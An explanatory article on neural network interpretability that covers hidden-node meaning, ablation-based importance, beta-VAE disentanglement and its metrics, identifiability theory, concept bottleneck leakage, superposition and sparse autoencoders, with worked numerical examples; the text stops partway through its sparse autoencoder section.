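# What hidden nodes in a neural network encode and how much they matter to its performance

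## Hidden nodes, learned representations and the two questions asked of them

A neural network is a program that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers using many simple units, called nodes, arranged in layers. Each node holds a single number. The input might be the pixels of a photograph, and the output a score for each of a thousand object names. Hidden layers sit between the input and the output, and their values appear in neither. People who want to understand or check a trained network try to work out what each hidden node's number represents and how much the network's performance depends on it.

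### What a layer computes and what training fixes

A node in a simple layered network computes its value in two steps. It takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer below, then passes that sum through a nonlinear function. In the notation of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, node j receives the total input

x_j = Σ_i w_ji y_i

and puts out

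y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j)),

where y_i is the output of node i below and w_ji is the weight on the connection between them. A bias, which is a constant added to the sum, shifts the point at which the node turns on. Take a node with inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −1. Its sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and its output is about 0.62. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum.

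A node's activation is its value for a particular input. A layer's representation of that input is the list of its nodes' activations.

Training adjusts the weights to shrink a loss, a single number for how far the outputs fall from the desired ones. Rumelhart and colleagues used

E = ½ Σ_c Σ_j (y_j,c − d_j,c)²,

which adds up, over training cases c and output nodes j, the squared gap between the actual output y and the desired output d. If the node above were an output node with a target of 1, it would contribute ½(0.62 − 1)², or about 0.07. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers E.

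This formula includes no targets for hidden nodes, whose desired states, as Rumelhart and colleagues put it, "are not specified by the task". Any hidden activations are acceptable if the outputs are correct, so whatever a hidden node comes to represent is a by-product of getting the outputs right.

### The family-tree network

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) gave an early demonstration that such by-products can be intelligible. He drew up two family trees of identical shape, one of twelve English people and one of twelve Italians. With twelve relationship words, such as "father" and "niece", the two trees yield 104 facts, each made up of a person, a relationship and a second person. The network received the first person and the relationship and had to supply the second person.

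The input layer had 24 nodes for people and 12 for relationships, with exactly one node on in each group. This input didn't indicate that Colin was English or young, and it made every pair of people equally similar. The person nodes fed six hidden nodes, and the relationship nodes fed another six. Both sets of six fed a central layer of twelve, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output nodes, one per person. Given "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to turn on two output nodes, one for each of Colin's aunts.

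Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 sweeps, then inspected the weights into the six person nodes. Because only one person's input node is on at a time, the weight from Colin's input node determines how a hidden node responds to Colin, and the node's 24 weights together show how it responds to each person. The first hidden node separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same place in the other tree had very similar representations. The second node encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and the sixth encoded the branch of the family. Nationality, generation and branch, which nobody had labelled, are latent factors, meaning variables behind the data that a representation may encode.

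These factors lowered the loss because they let one rule cover many facts. In Hinton's conventional family trees, a husband belongs to the same generation as his wife, so a network that encodes the wife's generation can narrow down the answer for every married woman. None of the six person nodes encoded sex, which Hinton attributed to the choice of relationship words. Each of the twelve relationships already fixes the sex of the answer, so the sex of the first person adds nothing, and one of the six relationship nodes only predicted the sex of the second person. A word like "spouse" would have created pressure to encode the first person's sex. A layer may lack even the property that seems most obvious to people because it doesn't help with the task.

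The network got all four facts held back from training right in one run, and three in a second run that started from different random weights. This is a very small test, and Hinton did not interpret the other three person nodes.

### Why the same task allows different hidden nodes

The meaning of a hidden node can vary even between networks that compute the same function, and this is easiest to see in networks without nonlinearities. Suppose one such network estimates the floor space of two-storey houses by adding the values of two hidden nodes, the ground-floor area g and the upper-floor area u. A second network holds g + u in its first node and g − u in its second, with output weights of 1 and 0. For a house with 60 square metres below and 40 above, the activations are 60 and 40 in the first network and 100 and 20 in the second, but both networks output 100.

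Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for networks with one linear hidden layer. If W₁ holds the weights into that layer and W₂ the weights out of it, then for any invertible matrix Q the replacement

W₁ → QW₁, W₂ → W₂Q⁻¹

changes the hidden representation and leaves the output exactly as it was. The freedom is wide enough that they could pick a perfect solution to a task about a hierarchy of items in which the items' hidden representations trace the shape of an elephant. A preference for small weights narrows things. Among the solutions with the smallest weights, the training data fix how similar any two items' representations are. Even these solutions can rotate freely, though, so what a single node holds is still arbitrary.

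A nonlinearity removes much of this freedom because it acts on each node separately, so a rotation before it no longer cancels out after it. Swapping two nodes along with their connections still never changes the output, and quite different solutions may also exist. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two nonlinear networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so plotting a hidden node over all pixels shows its complete behaviour. One network came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which visitors bred pictures with no fixed target. The other was trained by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the finished skull. The evolved network kept independent aspects of the picture largely apart, whereas the trained one split them up and mixed them across its nodes.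 These are toy networks that each produce one image, and Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that the finding extends to large models. The comparison does show that correct outputs do not guarantee hidden nodes of any particular kind.

### Local and distributed codes

Even where a layer does encode a factor, one node need not hold it. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, set out two ways of using a group of nodes. A local code gives each thing its own node. A distributed code represents each thing by a pattern over many nodes, and each node takes part in representing many things. Four nodes that are either on (1) or off (0) could represent four animals in either way:

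| Animal | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 |
| Lion | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Sparrow | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| Eagle | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 0 |

In the local code, the second node means "lion", and the four nodes can represent only four animals. In the distributed code, the second node is on for both the lion and the eagle, so only the whole pattern identifies either animal. Four such nodes can form sixteen patterns.

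Distributed codes also generalise without an added mechanism. If training strengthens the connections leading out of the cat's active nodes, it also partly changes the network's response to the lion, which shares one of those nodes. In the local code, the same training doesn't affect the response to the lion. But distributed codes can be ambiguous when two things are present at once. A cat and an eagle together turn on all four nodes, and so do a lion and a sparrow, so the active nodes don't show which pair is present.

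Hinton and colleagues also showed that nodes that each respond to a broad range of features can together represent a feature precisely. Suppose n nodes each respond to a zone of radius r in a feature space with k dimensions. The accuracy with which the active nodes jointly locate a feature is then proportional to n × r^(k−1). With six dimensions, doubling the radius makes each node less specific but the group 32 times more accurate, provided that few features are present at a time. Efficiency can therefore favour nodes that mean little on their own, which makes it harder to interpret a network one node at a time. The family-tree network used a local code at the input and output and a distributed code in between. Large networks may go further and store more features than they have nodes, which is called superposition.

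### A neuron in a present-day transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Its layers add to this list instead of replacing it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer i as

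r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾,

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ comes from the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and m⁽ⁱ⁾ comes from the MLP block, which works on each token separately. The model computes its scores for the next token from the final sum.

In a transformer, "neuron" means a node inside an MLP block, taken after the nonlinearity. Many current models use a gated design, for which Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, give the contribution of a single neuron as

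Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out.

Here x is the block's input from the residual stream, and each dot is a weighted sum. The function Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) passes large positive values almost unchanged and maps negative ones to slightly below zero. The first two factors, the gate and the input term, multiply to give a single number, the neuron's activation. The third, w_out, is a vector of weights that stays the same for every input. The neuron can only add or subtract a multiple of this vector to or from the residual stream.

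The sign matters because both factors can be negative. With a gate sum of 2 and an input term of −3, the activation is 1.76 × −3, or about −5.3, so the neuron subtracts its vector. With a gate sum of −2 and the same input term, both factors are negative and the activation is about +0.7. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the word "again". On 67.7 per cent of tokens its gate was positive and its input term negative, so it lowered the score of "again", often where the next word was an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". On 17.3 per cent of tokens both factors were negative, so it raised the score. The strongest of these cases came where "again" was a plausible next word, for example after "once". These activations are small, so a list of the neuron's largest positive activations would have missed them.

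What a neuron responds to is separate from what it adds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" in two unrelated settings: text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

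The nonlinearity also gives a reason to study these activations. Arora and colleagues describe MLP activations as a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. This makes the individual neurons natural axes, which a rotation would destroy. The MLP block's output is a sum of vectors and has no such axes.

### What a node encodes and how much it matters

The first question about any node is what it encodes, meaning which factor, if any, its activation tracks. The second is how important it is, meaning how much the network's performance depends on it. Knowing what a node encodes does not establish its importance, though it is easy to assume that a node with a clear meaning must be there for a reason.

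The second house network shows why that is a mistake. Its second node encodes g − u, the difference between the two floors, and its activations recorded over a thousand houses would match that difference perfectly. But the node's output weight is 0, so replacing its activation with any other number would not change any estimate.

Trained networks can contain information that their output does not depend on. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing, and Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found something similar in a vision transformer that counts shapes. The model has a representation for each patch of the image and one for a summary token, from which it makes its prediction. Huang and Chang trained probes, small classifiers that try to read the count from a representation, and separately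 swapped representations between images with different counts. In the final layers, probes on the patches containing objects were over 90 per cent accurate, but swapping those patches did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same kind of patch, yet a swap could change the model's answer from one object to two. Their preliminary explanation is that the last layers no longer pass information from the patches to the summary token. The experiment covers one model and twenty pairs of simple images, and it tests whole representations, not single nodes, but it is enough to show that what can be read from a representation and how much it affects the prediction need separate tests.

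Importance also has no value until somebody says what to measure. A common way of defining it is

importance of v = m(network, D) − m(network with v set to r, D),

where m is a measure of performance, D is a dataset and r is a replacement value. The substitution itself goes by the name of ablation. Each of the three choices can change the result, as the first house network shows. Take three houses that all have 60 square metres on the ground floor and have 20, 40 and 60 above. Set the ground-floor node to its average over these houses, which is 60, and no estimate changes, so the node has no importance. Set it to zero and every estimate is 60 square metres too low. If the measure is whether the network ranks the houses correctly by size, zero does no harm either. Now change the dataset to houses whose ground floors measure 40, 60 and 80, and even the average produces errors of 20, 0 and 20.

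Research on language models involves the same choices. Arora and colleagues studied how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. They used sentence openings such as "The parents" as the dataset, measured the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", and replaced activations with their averages. A neuron that matters a lot by this measure might matter little for arithmetic. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such measurement choices are part of the evidence for any interpretation, because different choices can give different views of the same network.

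Choosing what to remove needs the same care. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. The weakest activations are selected afresh each time the model runs, and a neuron that is weak on one passage may be among the strongest on the next, so the result does not show that nine neurons in ten are unused.

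## Training a network so that its latent factors can be interpreted

Ordinary training constrains only a network's outputs, so its hidden nodes can encode anything that helps produce the right ones. To make nodes interpretable, researchers can change the training so that each of a few nodes tracks one factor behind the data. The result is called a disentangled representation. In a network trained on pictures of chairs, for instance, one node might track the chair's width and another the direction it faces. Many attempts to learn such representations without labels start from a type of network called the variational autoencoder.

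### The variational autoencoder and the β-VAE

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to rebuild its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer of latent nodes. An encoder first turns the image x into two numbers for each latent node j, a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j. The network then draws the node's activation at random from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with that mean and spread:

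z_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j,

where ε_j is fresh noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Finally, a decoder tries to rebuild the image from the activations z. After training, researchers usually drop the noise and take the means as the representation.

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added a single adjustable number, β, to the training objective. The network maximises

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

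The first term measures reconstruction and rises as the decoder gives the original image a higher probability. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image, q(z|x), is from a fixed prior, p(z). In the prior, every latent node is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE.

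The KL term penalizes nodes for encoding information about the image. For one Gaussian node, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A node that ignores the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1, so its penalty is zero. A node with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a penalty of about 0.82. Using that node for the image is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 0.82 when β is 1, or by more than about 3.3 when β is 4.

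### What a larger β does to the latent nodes

Higgins and colleagues reasoned that a tight information budget pushes the network towards an economical description of the data, while the prior pushes it towards independent nodes. If independent factors produced the images, giving each factor its own node satisfies both pressures. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, made the argument more exact by splitting the average KL term into three parts:

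I(z; n) + KL(q(z) ‖ Π_j q(z_j)) + Σ_j KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j)).

Here n is the index of a training image, and q(z) is the distribution of latent activations over the whole dataset. The first part measures how much information the latent nodes carry about which image the network received. The second, the total correlation, is zero only when the nodes are statistically independent. The third measures how far each node's distribution is from its prior. Raising β increases the penalty on all three, but Chen and colleagues attribute the separation of the nodes to the penalty on total correlation. When they increased only that penalty, they got better-separated nodes and a better model of the data than a β-VAE gave at high β.

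The main test used 737,280 small images of hearts, ovals and squares, which varied in position, size and rotation. Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE on them with ten latent nodes and a β of 4. Two nodes tracked position, one tracked size and two tracked rotation. In the ordinary VAE, one node tracked rotation and each of the others mixed at least two factors. On photographs of celebrities, the ordinary VAE mixed the direction of the face with emotion and gender, while a β-VAE with a β of 250 separated them. The right β depends on the dataset and the network.

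Raising β makes reconstructed images blurrier, and factors that change only a few pixels may disappear from the representation. A higher β also doesn't always separate the factors better. Once the layer can carry less information than the factors contain, the network has to encode several factors in the same nodes, and they become entangled again. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) proposes relaxing the limit on how much information the layer can carry during training, which improves the reconstructions.

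### Scoring the separation

Varying one latent node and looking at how the output changes is a useful check, but comparing networks requires a numerical score. Higgins and colleagues took pairs of images that shared one factor and differed in the others, averaged the differences between their latent activations, and trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from that average. The classifier was 99.23 per cent accurate for the β-VAE and 61.58 per cent for the ordinary VAE. It was 84.9 per cent accurate for ten principal components of the raw pixels (the directions in which the pixels vary most), although such components do not generally line up with the factors. Chen and colleagues pointed out a weakness of this method, which is that the classifier can succeed even when no single node is devoted to the factor.

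Their alternative, the mutual information gap (MIG), compares the two nodes that carry the most information about each factor:

MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_best; v_k) − I(z_second; v_k)] / H(v_k).

K is the number of factors, I is mutual information, and H(v_k) is the entropy of factor v_k, which is the most information any node could carry about it. A factor with four equally common values has an entropy of 2 bits. If the best node carries 1.5 bits about it and the second-best carries 0.5, the gap is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

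The DCI scores separate three properties that a single number runs together. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, describe how to compute them. A probe learns to predict each factor from the nodes, and its reliance on each node goes into a table whose columns add up to 1. An invented example with three nodes and two factors could look like this:

| | Size | Colour | Disentanglement of the node |
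|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Node 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Node 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

Disentanglement (D) is calculated from the table's rows. Each node's score is 1 minus the entropy of its row, after rescaling the row to add up to 1 and taking logarithms to base K, here 2. Nodes 1 and 3 serve one factor each and score 1, while node 2 serves both equally and scores 0. D is the average of these scores, weighted by each node's share of the table's total (0.375, 0.25 and 0.375), which gives 0.75.

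Completeness (C) is calculated from each column, with logarithms to base 3 because there are three nodes. The entropy of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 is 0.51, so each factor scores 1 − 0.51 = 0.49, as does the whole table. The score is low because each factor is spread over two nodes. Informativeness (I) is 1 minus the probe's prediction error and is not shown in the table. All three scores are needed because a code can contain every factor perfectly and still mix them in every node.

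High scores can also mislead. *FAVAE* (2019), a study of sequences, notes that the MIG becomes large when one node holds all the factors, because no other node has information about any of them. The disentanglement score would be low in this case, since that node's row is evenly split among the factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports systematic differences between the scores, so anyone claiming that a network is disentangled needs to specify which score they used.

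### Why the data alone cannot pick out the factors

There is a deeper difficulty, which no choice of β removes by itself. Suppose that two independent factors, size s and brightness b, each follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Turn the pair by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (s − b)/√2, u₂ = (s + b)/√2.

Like s and b, the new variables are independent and have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A decoder can recover s and b from u₁ and u₂ in its first weighted sum and then draw exactly the same images. Yet each new variable mixes both factors. An image with s = 1 and b = 1 has u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1.41. If the size rises to 2 and the brightness stays the same, both variables change, to 0.71 and 2.12. A linear probe could still recover size and brightness without error, so informativeness would be perfect, but disentanglement would be zero.

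This is the same freedom that lets linear networks rotate their hidden nodes. It also exists in this nonlinear network because the latent nodes have no nonlinearity of their own to tie them to particular axes. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that the problem extends well beyond Gaussians. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations keep the distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every factor. A method that uses only the images cannot determine which set of variables produced them.

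Disentanglement is still possible in practice under the theorem, but any success must come from something besides the data distribution, such as a preference built into the network that happens to suit the dataset. Locatello and colleagues tested how dependable such preferences are by training more than 12,000 models, covering six variants of the VAE, six strengths of the added penalty and 50 random seeds on each of seven image datasets. All the models shared one architecture with ten latent nodes.

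The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. Most of the methods made the sampled activations uncorrelated, but the mean activations, which people examine, generally remained correlated.

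Locatello and colleagues also had no dependable way to find the good runs without labels, as neither the reconstruction error nor the training objective was a useful guide. Settings chosen on one dataset did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 59.3 per cent of trials on a different dataset, and in 54.9 per cent when the score changed too. Better-separated representations did not reliably let a later classifier learn from fewer examples. The researchers fixed their settings in advance, so other values might have favoured particular methods, but one β-VAE run with well-separated factors is weak evidence that the next run will be similar.

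### Extra information that restores the factors

A model is identifiable when fitting the data perfectly leaves only one possible set of latent variables, apart from trivial changes. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) showed that observing one more variable, such as a class label, a time index or the previous frame of a recording, can be enough to make a model identifiable. The latent variables must be independent once this extra variable is known, and their distributions must change with it in sufficiently varied ways.

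The rotation example shows why this helps. Suppose that size has variance 4 and brightness has variance 1 in the first half of a video, and that the variances swap in the second half. The covariance of the rotated variables u₁ and u₂ is half the difference between the variances, so it is 1.5 in the first half and −1.5 in the second. Over the whole video u₁ and u₂ look uncorrelated, but they are correlated within each half. The rotation therefore violates the requirement that latent nodes be independent at each time. It would have met that requirement if only the averages of the two factors had shifted and their variances had stayed equal to each other. Khemakhem and colleagues list this Gaussian case among their exceptions.

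Even in its strongest form, the guarantee doesn't establish which node encodes which factor, and each node may encode a stretched, reversed or otherwise transformed version of its factor. For example, the fourth node might encode size, with large activations for small objects. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and successful training. In a simulation with five factors and 40 time segments, the new model's latent nodes had an average correlation of over 95 per cent with the true factors, while an ordinary VAE and two disentangling variants failed to recover the factors.

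Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) used the same kind of information differently in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*. They trained a classifier to distinguish real pairings of data and time index from pairings with the index randomised. Interventions can also help, because changing only an object's size should alter one node of a separated code, whereas it alters two nodes of the rotated code.

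Text raises a further problem because it consists of discrete tokens. Khemakhem and colleagues originally extended their theorem to discrete data, then found an error in the proof and withdrew that part, so researchers have needed separate arguments for language models.

### Identifiability in language models

Two trained models can agree with each other without either matching the factors behind the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls agreement between training runs statistical identifiability and a match with the true factors structural identifiability. Earlier theory showed that, with unlimited data and perfect training, every run of a language model produces the same last representation before the output, up to an invertible linear transformation. Each node can still hold a different mixture in each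 run.

Nelson and colleagues extended the result to earlier layers, where training runs should agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error proportional to √(2L + L²), where L reflects how much the later layers stretch or shrink small distances. The square root is about 0.46 at L = 0.1 and still 0.14 at L = 0.01, so the guarantee is tight only if the later layers barely distort distances, which is hard to check in a real model. Independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for the most independent axes, can then remove much of the remaining rotation if the data are not Gaussian. Matching the true factors requires a further assumption about how the data were generated. On synthetic image benchmarks, a plain autoencoder followed by ICA matched or beat specialised disentangling methods.

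A second line of work connects the representation to human concepts directly. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that unobserved discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both a text and its next token. Under their conditions, a model trained to predict the next token ends up with a representation that is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of all the possible combinations of concept values. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, narrowed this to individual concepts:

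f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁|x); …; log p(z_ℓ|x)] + b.

Here f(x) is the representation of context x, each z is a concept, and A is an unknown matrix. If a passage is 99 per cent likely to be in the past tense and 1 per cent in the present, tense contributes the values −0.01 and −4.6. The matrix spreads these values, and those for every other concept, over many nodes, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one concept per node.

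The result depends on three conditions. The model's output weights must be varied enough, the context must almost determine every concept, and the probabilities of the concepts must not differ too sharply between possible next tokens. The second condition is demanding, since the opening words of a review may not reveal its sentiment.

Concept Component Analysis (ConCA) is meant to undo the mixing without labels. It trains a linear encoder, with a normalisation step, and a linear decoder to rebuild the representation, while a penalty allows only a few concept values to be probable at once. Without the assumption that few are probable at once, many different unmixings would fit equally well. The penalty has to act on something close to the exponential of each learned value, because a log-probability of zero means certainty, not absence.

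Liu and colleagues tested ConCA on models from the Pythia, Gemma and Qwen families, using 27 sets of counterfactual pairs, where the texts in each pair differ in one concept. ConCA's features correlated with the estimates of supervised probes at roughly 0.70 to 0.80. The correlations were roughly 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The probes' estimates rely on the same theorem as ConCA, so this comparison is not an independent test of the theory. In a more practical comparison on 113 classification datasets with few training examples, ConCA often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant.

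High separation scores are also a poor guide to whether altering a feature will change only one concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, and computed DCI scores for sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Disentanglement and informativeness were high but completeness was low, and a probe generally needed about ten features to read a concept as well as it could. The researchers then altered the strongest feature for each concept while the model processed text. This often shifted several concepts, even though nearly every feature had looked specific to one.

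### Comparing latent nodes with neurons in the macaque brain

If a β-VAE's latent nodes resemble single cells in a brain, the choice of axes is probably not entirely arbitrary. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2020) looked for such a resemblance in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons*. They used recordings from 159 neurons in face area AM, part of the macaque's visual system, made while the monkeys viewed photographs of faces (1,100 according to the preprint). They trained β-VAEs on faces from the same set and compared each latent node with each cell's average firing rate. One cell's firing rate tracked a latent node for hair thickness, and another's tracked one for smiling.

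Their alignment score is the completeness score applied to recorded neurons. It is high when a single latent node accounts for most of what the model can explain about a neuron's firing. They set a ceiling by comparing the recorded neurons with subsets of themselves, and the β-VAE's scores did not differ reliably from it (p = 0.43). Replacing the recorded responses with linear mixtures of them lowered the scores significantly. This control is directly relevant to the rotation problem because the mixtures combine the same neural responses along different axes.

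The β-VAE also aligned better with the neurons than every other model tested, including a supervised face-recognition network, an ordinary VAE, an autoencoder without the sampling step, and a hand-built model of faces. Among the β-VAEs, those that scored better on a label-free measure of disentanglement aligned better. Higgins and colleagues then predicted latent activations from the matching neurons and passed them to the decoder. Twelve neurons were enough for recognisable reconstructions of faces from a set of 62 that the network had not seen in training. The closest competing models needed twice as many neurons and produced poorer images.

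These results suggest that the β-VAE's built-in biases favor axes that also matter in this part of the brain, at least for faces. The evidence consists of correlations and reconstructions in one patch of cortex, so it doesn't establish that the brain learns by the same objective. The results are also consistent with the impossibility theorem, under which a built-in bias can succeed when it suits the data.

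### Giving nodes their concepts in advance

When people already know which concepts they want, they can assign them to nodes directly. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of labelled concepts from the input and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A bird classifier might have nodes for "hooked beak", "webbed feet" and "red breast", each with a target of 1 or 0 for every training photograph. One common way to train both stages together is to minimise

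answer loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

where λ sets how strongly the labels constrain the nodes. Labels remove the freedom to rotate or reorder, because each node has its own target. They also allow corrections: if the model has missed a hooked beak, a person can set that node to 1 and let the second stage compute a new answer.

The weak point is leakage, in which a concept node carries information beyond its concept. Suppose the classifier has to distinguish hawks from owls, which are equally common, and its only concept is "hooked beak". Both birds have hooked beaks, so the concept's true label is 1 for every photograph, and a classifier given only that label would be right half the time. But the node's activation can take any value between 0 and 1. If it is 0.95 for hawks and 0.85 for owls, rounding gives the correct label every time, and the second stage can still separate the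 species perfectly with a threshold of 0.9.

Joint training encourages leakage when λ is small, because the extra information lowers the answer loss while barely raising the concept loss. Leakage undermines the corrections that make these models attractive. For example, setting the owl's node to exactly 1, its true value, moves the owl to the hawks' side of the line, so the model predicts the wrong species.

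High concept accuracy therefore does not rule out leakage. A better check is to compare the model's accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the true concept labels. In the bird example, the model scores 100 per cent and the classifier 50, so the model must be using information other than the concept. Rounding the activations to 0 or 1 before the second stage stops this particular leak, but the model loses the accuracy it gained from it. Other leakage can remain, because systematic errors in the rounded concepts can also carry information about the answer. Adding the missing concepts, such as a flat face for the owls, lets the network make the distinction legitimately, but somebody has to identify and label them.

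## Separating the meanings mixed in one node

Researchers studying an existing network have to work with whatever its nodes encode, and many nodes are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When researchers adjusted images to raise the neuron's activation, they got cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. This suggests that the neuron isn't responding to a subtle resemblance between cats and cars.

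Such neurons also make a network's connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Neurons in language models also mix meanings. Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that those in a small model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each, according to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

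### The superposition hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that a network can store more features than it has nodes. In their usage, a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout. Each feature gets its own direction, and the directions overlap slightly. They studied this in a small network that squeezes a list of features x into fewer hidden nodes h and then tries to recover it:

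h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. With three equally important and equally rare features and two hidden nodes, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature back, the network multiplies the hidden activations by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Any two of these directions give −0.5. If the bias b is zero and each active feature has a value of 1, the readings are as follows:

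| Active features | Hidden activations | A, B, C before the ReLU | A, B, C after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network reconstructs a single active feature exactly because the ReLU removes the interference. It reconstructs two active features at half strength each, and three active features cancel out. The first hidden node changes with all three features, so anyone who studied only that node would call it polysemantic.

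Packing features in this way therefore works only when they are rarely active together. If each of the three is independently active on 5 per cent of inputs, about 5 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. The figure rises to 57 per cent if each is active on half of all inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that networks trained on frequently active features gave the most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest, while networks trained on rarer features stored more of them in overlapping directions. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had hidden nodes, because they could not remove the interference.

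Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far these findings carry over to real networks. Polysemantic nodes alone are also weak evidence of superposition. In the second house network, each node combined the areas of both floors, even though the two nodes could have stored one area each.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If only a few features are active at a time, it may be possible to recover them by looking for a few directions that add up to each representation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to do this from the activations of the first, whose weights stay fixed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two steps as

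f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here x is the representation under study. The encoder turns it into a code f, which is usually much longer than x but consists mostly of zeros. The nonlinearity σ, often a ReLU, keeps the code from going negative. The decoder then rebuilds the representation as x̂. Each entry of f is the activation of one SAE feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. In the basic version, training minimises

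‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i,

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation. Fixing every decoder direction at length 1 prevents the SAE from evading the penalty with small activations and long directions.

Suppose an SAE has learned the three triangle directions and receives the representation (1, 0). The code (1, 0, 0) rebuilds it exactly. So does (2, 1, 1), because B and C add up to (−1, 0). With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first code and 0.4 for the second, so it favours the code with one active feature. The penalty also shrinks activations. Lowering the first code's activation from 1 to 0.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty to 0.095, for a total of 0.0975, which is slightly lower than the exact code's total of 0.1.

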